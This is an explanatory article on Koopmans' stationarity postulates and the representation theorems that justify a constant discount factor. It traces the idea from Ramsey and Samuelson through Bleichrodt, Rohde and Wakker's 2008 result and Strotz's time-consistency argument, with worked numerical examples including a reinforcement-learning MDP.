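# Koopmans' stationarity axioms and when a constant discount factor is rationally justified

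## Preferences over time and what it means to justify a discount factor

In economics and decision theory, a discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the value of an outcome once for each period until it occurs. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a benefit worth 10 units today counts for 9 if it comes next year and 8.1 the year after. Economists usually write the factor as β or δ, and computer scientists as γ. Using the same factor for every period is called constant or exponential discounting. It is the standard way to model how people weigh present against future outcomes, and a standard way to define an artificial agent's objective.

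A separate question is whether a rational person has any reason to use a fixed discount factor rather than one that varies with circumstances. The best-known line of answers begins with *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), in which the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked what a few simple conditions on a person's rankings of possible futures imply about discounting.

### Programs and the discounted sum

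The simplest kind of future to rank is a program (or stream): an endless sequence of outcomes $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$, one per period, with no choices left to make and no chance events inside it. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number for how good it is in the period when it occurs. The discounted sum then gives the whole program a number:

$$U(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u(x_t) = u(x_0) + \gamma u(x_1) + \gamma^2 u(x_2) + \cdots$$

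A person who discounts exponentially prefers the program with the larger discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, a program worth 10 now and nothing afterwards has the sum 10, while one worth 12 two periods from now and nothing otherwise has the sum 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the person prefers the first. If both programs are delayed by one period and preceded by the same outcome, worth 5, the sums become 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and 5 + 0.9 × 9.72 = 13.748. The person still prefers the first program, because the delay multiplies both original sums by 0.9 and the added outcome raises both by 5. A program worth 1 in every period forever has the finite sum 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

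### Where the constant factor came from

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, used a constant rate of discount while working out how much of its income a nation should save. He did not approve of it. Discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible", in his view, and came from weakness of imagination, so he left it out of his main result. (Without discounting, the total over an endless future can be infinite. Ramsey got round this by adding up how far each moment falls short of the greatest obtainable enjoyment, which he called Bliss.)

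When he did allow discounting, though, he insisted on a constant rate, because a varying one would make generations disagree even if they shared one system of preferences. Suppose the people of 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years ahead of them and a lower one after that. They would use the lower rate to weigh enjoyments in 2000 against enjoyments in 2050. The people alive in 2000, following the same rule from their own date, would use the higher rate for the same comparison. This argument concerns only the shape of discounting, and someone who rejects discounting altogether can accept it, since a factor of 1 is constant too.

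The formula that economists took up comes from Paul Samuelson's five-page article "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937). *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to recover a person's utility function from behaviour, and used spending over time to do it. In his setup, a person receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spends it gradually, while the unspent part earns interest at a rate $r$. If this person discounts utility at a constant rate π and maximizes the total, then the marginal utility of spending at time $t$ must equal $\lambda e^{(\pi - r)t}$, where λ is a constant that sets the unit. An observer who knows π can therefore infer the utility function from the spending. If the rate changed over time in some unknown way, the observer could not tell a change in discounting from a feature of the utility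 function.

Samuelson used a constant rate to make the measurement possible. He assumed it "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that anybody maximizes such a total. As Fievet points out, he did notice that, under his equations, a person who restarts discounting from each new date will stick to the original spending plan. But he did not defend the formula as a guide to what is good for people. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, quote him disavowing any connection between it and "any welfare concept".

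Economists adopted it almost at once anyway, both to describe behaviour and to set a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to the formula's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. They contrast it with the earlier account of the Scottish economist John Rae. In 1834, Rae explained saving by several separate motives, including the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasures. Samuelson's formula combines all of these into one number. This matters for justification because a factor of 0.9 could represent plain impatience or a one-in-ten chance each year that the benefit never arrives, and a reason to discount for that risk does not justify impatience.

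### What a representation theorem does

A formula chosen for convenience may still have good grounds, and the usual way to look for them is a representation theorem. Such a theorem lists conditions, stated purely in terms of a person's preferences, and proves that they hold exactly when some version of the formula reproduces those preferences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, put Koopmans' result in this form. They show that discounted utility describes a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy a list of conditions, and that the preferences then determine the discount factor uniquely.

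Anyone who accepts every condition on the list must also accept the formula, and no choice of $u$ and γ fits considered preferences that violate even one. The formula is therefore exactly as well justified as the conditions taken together, so a person can assess it by thinking about particular comparisons one at a time instead of an abstract sum. Some conditions, such as continuity (roughly, that tiny changes in outcomes never cause jumps in preference), are mostly there for the mathematics, and the dispute is about the others.

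Such a justification is worthless if its conditions mention the formula. Bleichrodt and colleagues criticize an earlier treatment of decisions under uncertainty for using expected utility itself to define which options its conditions covered. They note that if this were allowed, one could adopt "maximizes expected utility" as an axiom, and the theorem would be a tautology.

A representation theorem does not determine the value of the discount factor. One person's rankings may fit γ = 0.9 and another's γ = 0.5, even though both people satisfy every condition. The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the conditions. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans never argued that the discounting model was psychologically or normatively plausible, but his theorem still gave it legitimacy.

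### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Koopmans took his inspiration, according to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, from the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved for choices under uncertainty. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The computer scientist Silviu Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, states a version with four conditions, usually known as the vNM axioms:

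- Asymmetry: nobody prefers $p$ to $q$ and also $q$ to $p$.
- Negative transitivity: if $p$ is not better than $q$, and $q$ is not better than $r$, then $p$ is not better than $r$.
- Independence: if $p$ is better than $q$, then some chance of $p$ and otherwise $r$ is better than the same chance of $q$ and otherwise $r$.
- Continuity: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

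Preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a function $U$ on outcomes such that

$$p \succ q \iff \sum_z p(z)\,U(z) > \sum_z q(z)\,U(z),$$

that is, when the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem also states how much freedom remains in choosing $U$. Another function $U'$ represents the same preferences if and only if $U' = aU + b$ for some positive number $a$ and some constant $b$.

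Suppose someone likes a weekend by the sea best, a weekend at home next and a weekend at work least, and is indifferent between home for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the sea and a 40% chance of work. If the sea has utility 1 and work has utility 0, home must have utility 0.6. If the sea has utility 70 and work has utility 20, home must have utility 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Each utility on the second scale is 50 times the utility on the first, plus 20. We can choose only the origin and unit of the scale, because home must be 60% of the way from work to the sea on every scale that represents these preferences.

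Much of the later theory of discounting relies on this uniqueness. If two utility functions rank all lotteries identically, one must equal $a$ times the other plus $b$. When the two functions are the value of a future as seen today and the value of the same future as seen tomorrow, today's value equals $a$ times tomorrow's plus $b$, so $a$ is a discount factor and $b$ is the reward collected in between. The theorem does not require $a$ to be the same in every situation or to be less than 1.

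The per-period utility $u$ inside the discounted sum can likewise be rescaled and shifted without changing any rankings. Replacing $u$ with $au + b$, where $a > 0$, multiplies every program's sum by $a$ and shifts it by $b/(1-\gamma)$. Other transformations can change how programs rank, even if they keep the outcomes within a period in the same order. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a program with utility 3 now and 0 afterward beats one with utility 1.5 in each of the first two periods and 0 afterward, by 3 to 2.85. If we take square roots of all the utilities, the second program wins by about 2.33 to 1.73.

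### Three conditions about time

The vNM axioms concern risk and do not by themselves relate one date to another, so the arguments for a constant factor use other conditions to do that. Stationarity holds when delaying two programs by one period, and putting the same first outcome before each, does not change their ranking, as with the programs worth 10 and 9.72 above. Dynamic consistency holds when the plan a person prefers now for some later date is still the one they prefer when that date comes. Time invariance holds when preferences over delays measured from the present do not depend on the calendar date.

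Stationarity compares rankings that a person makes on a single day, while the other two conditions compare rankings made on different days, so a person can satisfy one without the others. But *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) proves that any two of the conditions imply the third.

### Adding actions and chance

Programs leave out actions and luck. The usual model that includes them is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step and a discount factor. The state has to contain everything from the past that bears on what happens next. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a small example in which a manager looks after a bus engine and decides each period whether to keep or replace it, with γ = 0.9:

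| Mileage (state) | Action | Reward | Mileage next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1 | Low or high, with probability 0.5 each |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | Low |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | High |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | Low |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or more generally to each history. Examples are "keep at low mileage, replace at high" and "never replace." A trajectory is one realized sequence of states and actions, such as low, keep, low, keep, high, replace, and so on. The rewards for those first three steps are 1, 1 and −0.5, and their discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 1.495.

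The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Under the policy that replaces at high mileage, the values of the two states satisfy

$$V_{\text{low}} = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5\,V_{\text{low}} + 0.5\,V_{\text{high}}), \qquad V_{\text{high}} = -0.5 + 0.9\,V_{\text{low}}.$$

The solution is about 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage, and no policy does better. Never replacing is worth about 3.45 at low mileage and 2 at high mileage. Equations like this, which split a value into the reward now and the discounted value of what follows, are called Bellman equations.

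Pitis defines preferences over prospects rather than over trajectories or policies. A prospect is a pair of a starting state and a policy, with all chance events still unresolved. If the engine happens to stay at low mileage for ten periods, both policies produce the same trajectory, although from low mileage one policy is worth 5.34 and the other 3.45. The trajectory doesn't include what the manager would have done had the engine worn out. A policy without a starting state is also not enough, since one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

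### Two roles for one number

In economics, the discount factor describes a person's preferences. Rawat calls it a structural parameter, meaning that economists treat a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption as a basic fact about that person. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions bring reward, the same symbol often serves a more technical purpose. It keeps infinite sums of rewards finite. In the engine example, no reward exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor also makes the calculation converge. If we start with any guess at the best values of the states and repeatedly update it with the Bellman equation for the best action, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size within 44 rounds. Practitioners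 therefore often choose γ as they would any other setting of the algorithm. Pitis likewise says that the fixed factor was historically adopted for practical reasons, and observes that nobody had established that it suits general purposes such as modelling human preferences.

But the choice of γ can change which policy is best. In the engine example, replacing a worn engine stops being worthwhile if γ falls below about 0.61. At γ = 0.5, starting from high mileage, never replacing is worth 0.4 and the policy that replaces is worth only 0.2. An engineer who lowered γ that far just to speed up the calculation would get a different recommendation for the manager, even though neither the engine nor the manager's preferences had changed.

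## 1960 to 1972: Koopmans' postulates and the proof of a constant factor

Koopmans took up the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to bring future satisfactions forward. He asked whether someone who can rank endless programs, and whose ranking meets a few simple conditions, must be impatient. In 1960 he showed that this is so, at least for certain broad classes of programs. Those conditions do not make the discount factor constant, and he had to strengthen one of them to get that result.

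### The five postulates

Koopmans stated his postulates for a function $U$ that gives every program a number, with higher numbers for better programs. Only the order of the numbers matters. According to the HET Website, he assumed in 1960 that such a function exists and connected it to conditions on preferences in 1972. In the list below, $a$ and $b$ are single outcomes, $x$ and $y$ are programs, and $(a, x)$ is the program that starts with $a$ and continues with $x$, delayed by one period.

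- Continuity (Postulate 1): for every program $x$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $U(y)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $U(x)$ whenever $y$ stays within $\delta$, in every period, of $x$ or of some program exactly as good as $x$.
- Sensitivity (Postulate 2): a change in the first outcome alone sometimes matters. There are $a$, $b$ and $x$ with $U(a,x) > U(b,x)$.
- Limited non-complementarity (Postulate 3): the ranking of first outcomes does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of continuations does not depend on the first outcome. If $U(a,x) \ge U(b,x)$, then $U(a,y) \ge U(b,y)$ (Postulate 3a). If $U(a,x) \ge U(a,y)$, then $U(b,x) \ge U(b,y)$ (Postulate 3b).
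- Stationarity (Postulate 4): for some first outcome $a$, $U(a,x) \ge U(a,y)$ exactly when $U(x) \ge U(y)$. Together with Postulate 3b, this holds for every first outcome.
- Best and worst program (Postulate 5): there are programs $x^-$ and $x^+$ such that $U(x^-) \le U(x) \le U(x^+)$ for every $x$.

Someone who wants fish today unless there will be fish tomorrow violates Postulate 3a. Ranking programs by their average over an infinite future violates sensitivity, because no single period can change that average and so the present has no weight. *Recursive Utility* (Becker and Boyd, 2002) uses this example to show why the sensitivity postulate is included.

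### What follows from them

Becker and Boyd give a short proof that these conditions split the utility of a program into a part for now and a part for later. Pick any program $x^*$ as a reference and define $u(a) = U(a, x^*)$. If two first outcomes $a$ and $b$ have the same $u$, then by Postulate 3a they are equally good in front of every other continuation too. The first outcome therefore affects the total only through $u(a)$. Stationarity does the same for the continuation. If $U(x) = U(y)$, then $U(a,x) = U(a,y)$, so the continuation affects the total only through its own utility. There must then be some function $V$ with

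$$U(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = V\big(u(x_0),\; U(x_1, x_2, \dots)\big).$$

This is the recursive form, and economists call $V$ the aggregator. By stationarity, $V$ rises whenever the utility of the continuation rises. The discounted sum is the special case $V = u(x_0) + \gamma\,U(x_1, x_2, \dots)$, in which one more unit of future utility always adds γ units to the total. With other aggregators, the weight on the future can vary with circumstances.

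Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, defined a quantity that takes the place of γ when the aggregator has some other shape. They wrote the aggregator directly in terms of consumption, as $V(x, U)$, and set

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial U} \quad \text{at} \quad U = U(x, x, x, \dots).$$

For a person who consumes $x$ in every period, a small extra amount next period is worth $\alpha(x)$ times the same extra amount now. This factor may vary with $x$, and relabelling utilities cannot remove the variation. Relabelling multiplies the derivative by the slope of the relabelling function at today's utility and divides it by the function's slope at the continuation's utility. In a constant program those two utilities are equal, so the slopes cancel.

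Beals and Koopmans also showed that $\alpha(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 under their assumptions. Write $U_c(x)$ for the utility of consuming $x$ forever. The recursive form gives $U_c(x) = V(x, U_c(x))$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\big(1 - \alpha(x)\big)\,U_c'(x) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}.$$

Because more consumption is an improvement, whether now or in every period, $1 - \alpha(x)$ must be positive. Some impatience is therefore unavoidable, even though it was not assumed. Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson (1964) studied a related property called weak time perspective, which means that, on a suitable scale, the gap in utility between two programs never widens when both are postponed and the same outcome is placed before each.

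### Five postulates without a constant factor

One of Becker and Boyd's examples, which they trace to Larry Epstein and a co-author named Hynes, is a utility function whose discount factor depends on current consumption. Suppose consumption in each period can be anything from 1 to 5, and let the factor be $\Gamma(c) = 1 - c/10$, so that it falls from 0.9 at the lowest level to 0.5 at the highest. The utility of a program is

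$$U(x) = -\Gamma(x_0) - \Gamma(x_0)\Gamma(x_1) - \Gamma(x_0)\Gamma(x_1)\Gamma(x_2) - \cdots$$

or, in recursive form,

$$U(x) = -\Gamma(x_0) + \Gamma(x_0)\,U(x_1, x_2, \dots).$$

All the utilities are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Consuming 1 forever has utility −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, and consuming 5 forever has utility −0.5/(1 − 0.5) = −1. This person gives the future less weight when they consume more today.

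These preferences satisfy all five postulates. We can rewrite the utility as $-\Gamma(x_0)\,(1 - U(x_1, x_2, \dots))$, where $1 - U(x_1, x_2, \dots)$ is always positive. More consumption today is therefore preferred whatever follows, and a better continuation is preferred whatever is consumed today. Consuming 5 forever is the best program and consuming 1 forever is the worst. The utility function is continuous and depends on first-period consumption.

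Now let this person choose between consuming 5 and then 1, or 4 and then 3, with the same consumption afterwards in either case:

| Consumption in all later periods | Utility of 5, then 1 | Utility of 4, then 3 | Preferred start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.40 | −1.44 | 5, then 1 |
| 1 | −5.00 | −4.80 | 4, then 3 |

No discounted sum can produce this reversal. In a discounted sum, the shared later periods add the same amount to both programs, so the choice depends only on whether $u(5) + \gamma u(1)$ is larger than $u(4) + \gamma u(3)$. The answer is the same in both rows, whatever $u$ and γ are. The five postulates therefore do not imply a constant discount factor.

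Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance, the three conditions that Halevy related to one another, also do not imply a constant discount factor. Recursive utility functions in general satisfy all three, as Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2024) point out. The person in the example never abandons a plan, because next year they will rank the remaining programs with the same function $U$, which agrees with how they rank them today. Ramsey's objection to a varying rate does not apply either, because the factor in the example changes with consumption and not with distance from the present. People at every date who share $U$ therefore agree about which continuation is best.

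### The stronger postulate

Koopmans reached the discounted sum in Section 14 of his paper by adding a condition that he numbered 3′a. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, are explicit that only this condition takes him beyond the recursive form. In symbols, for all outcomes $a, b, c, d$ and all continuations $x$ and $y$,

$$U(a,b,x) \ge U(c,d,x) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U(a,b,y) \ge U(c,d,y).$$

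Postulate 3a covers the first period alone, and 3′a covers the first two periods together. Postulate 3′a means that how much a person would give up today to have more tomorrow cannot depend on what comes after tomorrow. The person choosing between 5 then 1 and 4 then 3 violates it. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the same condition initial-tradeoff independence and include it among the conditions that their theorem shows are jointly necessary and sufficient for a discounted sum. Anyone whose preferences follow a discounted sum must therefore satisfy it, but the theorem does not show that a rational person must.

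This condition is easy to overlook because it can enter a derivation as a technical convenience. On HET Website, Gonçalo Fonseca presents the five postulates as Koopmans' axioms for the discounted sum, but partway through the derivation he assumes that the utility of the first two periods is the sum of two functions, one for each period. He later acknowledges relying on "additive separability". Even with that assumption, his argument has a gap. He obtains the discount factor by comparing the slopes of the two functions at a single point, but their ratio could be 0.9 there and different elsewhere. To show that one function is a multiple of the other everywhere, he would have to apply stationarity to the whole sum.

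Sources also date the result differently. Asheim and colleagues attribute the characterization of discounting to Koopmans' 1960 paper, while Sagara (2007), in *Representation of Preference Orderings on Lp-spaces by Integral Functionals*, credits his 1972 article with the first axioms for additive utility over an infinite horizon. As Sagara describes it, Koopmans cut the infinite programs down to a finite number of periods, applied Gérard Debreu's theorem, which represents separable preferences as a sum of utilities, and then extended the result to the infinite horizon by taking limits. Bleichrodt and colleagues' proof follows a similar plan, with weaker assumptions and fewer technical restrictions.

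### From two separable periods to a sum

The proof starts with programs that eventually settle on one outcome forever, such as $(x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}, c, c, c, \dots)$. For a given $T$, only $T + 1$ outcomes can vary, so theorems about finitely many components apply to these programs.

A set of periods is separable if the ranking of outcomes in those periods does not depend on the common outcomes in the others. By initial-tradeoff independence, the set {0, 1} is separable. Now put some outcome $m$ in front of everything. By stationarity,

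$$(m,a,b,x) \succsim (m,c,d,x) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (a,b,x) \succsim (c,d,x),$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The comparison on the right does not depend on $x$, and it does not contain $m$. The one on the left therefore depends on neither, which makes {1, 2} separable. Putting another outcome in front makes {2, 3} separable, and so on for every adjacent pair. Stationarity also makes everything after the first period separable as a block, since $(m,x) \succsim (m,y)$ exactly when $x \succsim y$, whatever $m$ is. Repeating this step shows that everything after any given period is separable too. Sensitivity carries forward in the same way, so every period matters.

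A theorem by the economist William Gorman (1968) then covers the remaining sets. If two separable sets overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection and the parts of each outside the other, both separately and combined, are also separable. The sets {0, 1} and {1, 2} overlap in period 1, so {0, 1, 2}, {0}, {1}, {2} and {0, 2} are separable. Applying the theorem in the same way to {2, 3} and later pairs shows that every set of periods is separable.

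When every set of periods is separable, utility can be a sum because a change in one period can measure changes in another. Take a fixed improvement in period 1, from $p$ to $q$, as the yardstick. Starting from some outcome $a_0$ in period 0, let $a_1$ be the outcome for which $a_1$ with $p$ is as good as $a_0$ with $q$, and let $a_2$ be the outcome for which $a_2$ with $p$ is as good as $a_1$ with $q$. The steps from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and from $a_1$ to $a_2$ offset the same improvement, so they count as equal amounts of utility. Separability ensures that these measurements don't change with the outcomes in other periods, and that the two steps are also equal when measured with a yardstick from period 2. With only two periods there is no second yardstick, and a sum may not exist. Sagara notes that Koopmans gave a counterexample for two components, and that the additive form requires at least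 three.

The result is a utility function of the form

$$u_0(x_0) + u_1(x_1) + \cdots + u_{T-1}(x_{T-1}) + R_T(c),$$

where each period has its own function and $R_T(c)$ is the value of receiving $c$ forever from period $T$ on. Nothing so far relates the function for one period to the function for another.

### From a sum to a constant factor

Additive utility functions are unique in much the same way as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If two sums rank all programs identically, each function in the second sum equals a positive number $k$ times the matching function in the first, plus a constant. The constants may differ from period to period, but $k$ must be the same in every period, because doubling one period's function while tripling another's would change the person's trade-offs between those two periods.

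Suppose now that $x$ is a program, and compare its utility with the utility of $(m, x)$:

$$\begin{aligned} x &: \quad u_0(x_0) + u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \cdots \\ (m,x) &: \quad u_0(m) + u_1(x_0) + u_2(x_1) + u_3(x_2) + \cdots \end{aligned}$$

By stationarity, delaying all programs behind $m$ leaves their ranking unchanged. The term $u_0(m)$ is the same for all of them and can be dropped. That leaves two sums that represent the same ranking of $x$, one with the functions $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the other with $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$. By uniqueness, there is a single positive number γ such that

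$$u_{t+1} = \gamma\,u_t + \text{constant} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If we take the same outcome as the zero point in every period, the constants disappear, so $u_1 = \gamma u_0$, $u_2 = \gamma^2 u_0$, and in general $u_t = \gamma^t u$, where $u = u_0$ is the function for the first period. The discount factor is constant because the same one-period shift relates each function to the next.

A constant factor requires both conditions. Someone who puts weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 on the first three periods can satisfy separability but violates stationarity, because they trade period 0 against period 1 at a rate of 0.6, and period 1 against period 2 at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The person whose factor is $1 - c/10$ satisfies stationarity but violates initial-tradeoff independence.

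Earlier writers often assumed separability for many more sets of periods, or first derived a separate weight for each period and then added conditions to make the weights constant. Bleichrodt and colleagues need to assume separability only for the first two periods, because stationarity implies the rest.

### Why the factor is below 1

So far γ could be any positive number. To narrow it down, look at the value $R(c)$ of receiving $c$ forever, measured from the period in which it begins. Receiving $c$ forever is the same as receiving $c$ once and then receiving it forever from the next period on, so

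$$R(c) = u(c) + \gamma R(c).$$

If γ were 1, this equation would make $u(c)$ zero for every outcome, so the outcome in the first period could not matter, which contradicts sensitivity. For any other γ, the solution is $R(c) = u(c)/(1-\gamma)$.

If γ is above 1, the denominator is negative, and a better outcome becomes worse when it lasts forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. If γ = 2 and the utility of cake is 1 and of bread 0, cake for the first ten days and bread ever after is worth 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, and bread forever is worth 0. But cake forever is worth 1/(1 − 2) = −1, so this person ranks it below bread forever.

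This ranking is continuous on the programs that eventually settle down, and it satisfies stationarity and initial-tradeoff independence. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude it with a condition called tail robustness. If a program $x$ is better than getting $b$ forever, then following $x$ up to a sufficiently distant date and switching to $b$ afterwards must also be better than $b$ forever. If $x$ is worse than $b$ forever, then following $x$ up to a sufficiently distant date and then switching must also be worse than $b$ forever. The cake eater violates this condition by ranking cake forever below bread forever, but cake until any date and bread afterwards above bread forever. With tail robustness, γ must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1.

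Impatience then follows for any two outcomes. Suppose $a$ is better than $b$, and a person can have them in either order over the next two periods. Having $a$ first raises the total by $u(a) + \gamma u(b) - u(b) - \gamma u(a) = (1-\gamma)(u(a) - u(b))$, which is positive. This justification for discounting depends on ranking endless programs and on requiring that the distant future not reverse a comparison as it does for the cake eater. It does not depend on a weak imagination or the risk of dying early. Over a finite horizon there is no $R(c)$, so this argument does not exclude a factor of 1 or more.

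The same difficulty arises in other attempts to treat all periods alike. Diamond (1965) proved that no continuous ranking can both be indifferent to swapping outcomes among finitely many periods and count every improvement in any period as an improvement overall. Koopmans summarized his own findings in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He wrote that no utility function for all consumption paths can combine "timing neutrality" with the other reasonable postulates that every utility function used until then had satisfied. Ramsey's undiscounted sum is not a counterexample because it does not rank all constant programs, which Koopmans and his successors require. Any program that stays at a fixed level below Bliss forever has an infinite total shortfall, so the sum cannot rank two such programs.

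### Measuring the factor with one question

Since the theorem makes γ unique, a person's answer to a single well-chosen question can reveal it. Suppose that someone's years are of two kinds, those with a month's holiday and those without, and that she prefers having the holiday. Give a year with a holiday the utility 1 and a year without one the utility 0. She tells us that she is indifferent between these two programs:

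- a holiday in each of the first seven years and none afterwards;
- no holiday in the first seven years and one in every year after that.

The first program is worth $1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^6 = (1 - \gamma^7)/(1-\gamma)$, and the second is worth $\gamma^7/(1-\gamma)$. If they are equally good, then $1 - \gamma^7 = \gamma^7$, so $\gamma^7 = 0.5$ and γ is about 0.906. This result doesn't depend on how much she likes holidays, because their utility multiplies both sides.

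We can now predict choices that she has never considered. Suppose she can have either a single holiday thirty years from now or two holidays, thirty-seven and thirty-eight years from now. The single holiday is worth $\gamma^{30}$, or about 0.0513. The pair is worth $\gamma^{37} + \gamma^{38}$, or about 0.0489, so she should take the single holiday. If the pair comes one year earlier, its value rises to about 0.0539 and she should take the pair. By stationarity, she would also choose a single holiday now over two holidays seven and eight years from now.

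If her actual choices differ, she violates at least one of the conditions. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard stationarity as the most critical condition empirically, since researchers use it both to justify the discounted sum and to show that people depart from it. No single number would work for the person whose factor is $1 - c/10$. When asked about small changes to a life at consumption level 1, that person would reveal a factor of 0.9, but at level 5 they would reveal a factor of 0.5.

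### Bounded utility and the repair of 2008

Koopmans never said exactly which programs a person must be able to rank. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that if the person ranks every possible sequence of outcomes, then Koopmans' conditions, even without Postulate 5, force the utility function $u$ to be bounded, meaning that there is a level it can never exceed. Koopmans had not foreseen this. He claimed his result only for bounded programs, a restriction he intended Postulate 5 to impose, and speculated that the result might extend further if he dropped that postulate.

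To see why, let the outcomes be non-negative amounts of money, and suppose that $u$ has no upper limit. Some programs then have an infinite discounted sum. With γ = 0.9 and $u(x) = x$, for example, the program 1, 1/0.9, 1/0.81, … contributes 1 in every period. Every program with an infinite sum ranks above every program with a finite sum. Koopmans also assumed that the values of $U$ fill an interval, so the finite-sum programs must occupy its lower part and the infinite-sum programs its upper part. The point where the two parts meet would have to be the value of either a best finite-sum program or a worst infinite-sum program.

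There is no best finite-sum program, because we can always add a little to the first outcome and the sum stays finite. There is also no worst infinite-sum program, because we can always take a little away from one positive outcome and the sum stays infinite. The contradiction disappears only if no program has an infinite sum, which requires $u$ to have an upper bound. Peter Fishburn discovered that the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for decisions under uncertainty, published in 1954, had the same unintended implication.

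This is a substantial restriction. It excludes even ordinary utility functions, such as the square root of consumption. It also means that some losses today are too large for any amount of money next year to compensate. If utility runs from 0 up to a limit of 1, and γ = 0.9, then a person whose utility drops from 0.95 to 0 this year loses more than any improvement next year could make up for, because even the largest possible improvement is worth less than 0.9 today.

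Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the restriction by requiring people to rank fewer programs. The domain must include every program that eventually becomes constant. Beyond those, it may include any others that satisfy tail robustness and a condition called constant-equivalence, which holds when some constant program is exactly as good as the program in question. Both conditions refer only to preferences, so the theorem is not circular. Their theorem states that preferences on such a domain have a discounted-sum representation, with a continuous $u$ that is not constant, if and only if they satisfy the following:

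- the ranking is complete and transitive, the first period matters, and preferences are continuous over the programs that become constant after any given date;
- every program in the domain satisfies constant-equivalence and tail robustness;
- initial-tradeoff independence and stationarity hold.

Constant-equivalence and tail robustness extend the proof from programs that settle down to those that never do. Suppose that $x$ is exactly as good as receiving $a$ forever, and let $b$ be any slightly worse outcome. By tail robustness, following $x$ up to a distant date and then receiving $b$ forever is still better than receiving $b$ from the start. Both of these programs settle down, so the discounted sum already applies to them. The two programs are identical after the switch, so the early part of $x$ must have a larger discounted sum than $b$ would have over the same periods. Since $b$ can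 be as close to $a$ as we like, the running total for $x$ cannot settle below the value of $a$ forever. The same argument with slightly better outcomes shows that it cannot settle above that value. The discounted sum of $x$ therefore converges, and it equals the value of the constant program that is exactly as good. (If $a$ is already the worst or best possible outcome, the limit on that side is immediate.)

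When every program in the domain stays between two fixed outcomes, a simpler condition can replace tail robustness, namely that a program at least as good as another in every period, and better in one, must be better overall. Tail robustness is important when outcomes can grow without limit. In one of Bleichrodt and colleagues' examples, amounts may grow by a factor of up to $g$ in each period, and multiplying all the amounts in two programs by the same number never changes their ranking. The utility function must then be a power of the amount, $u(x) = x^s$, and tail robustness holds exactly when $\gamma g^s < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and square-root utility, the theorem covers programs that grow by up to about 23% per period. At 25% growth, the discounted sum is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

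## 1955 to 2015: does rationality require stationarity and separability?

Stationarity and separability are the most important conditions behind Koopmans' theorem. The usual defence of stationarity is that people who violate it make plans and then abandon them.

### Plans that people later abandon

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years in the way that looks best today. He asked whether this person would keep to the plan if they could reconsider it later, supposing that nothing unexpected happened in between. In general they would not. Write λ(k) for the weight on an outcome k years away. In 1956 the person weighs 1957 against 1958 in the ratio λ(1) to λ(2). When 1957 arrives, those two years are zero and one year away, so the ratio is λ(0) to λ(1). The person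 is sure to confirm the plan only if the two ratios are equal. The same goes for every later pair of years, so with λ(0) = 1,

$$\frac{\lambda(1)}{\lambda(0)} = \frac{\lambda(2)}{\lambda(1)} = \frac{\lambda(3)}{\lambda(2)} = \cdots = \gamma, \qquad \lambda(k) = \gamma^k.$$

Strotz named this the harmony case. It is Ramsey's argument about generations, applied to the successive stages of one life.

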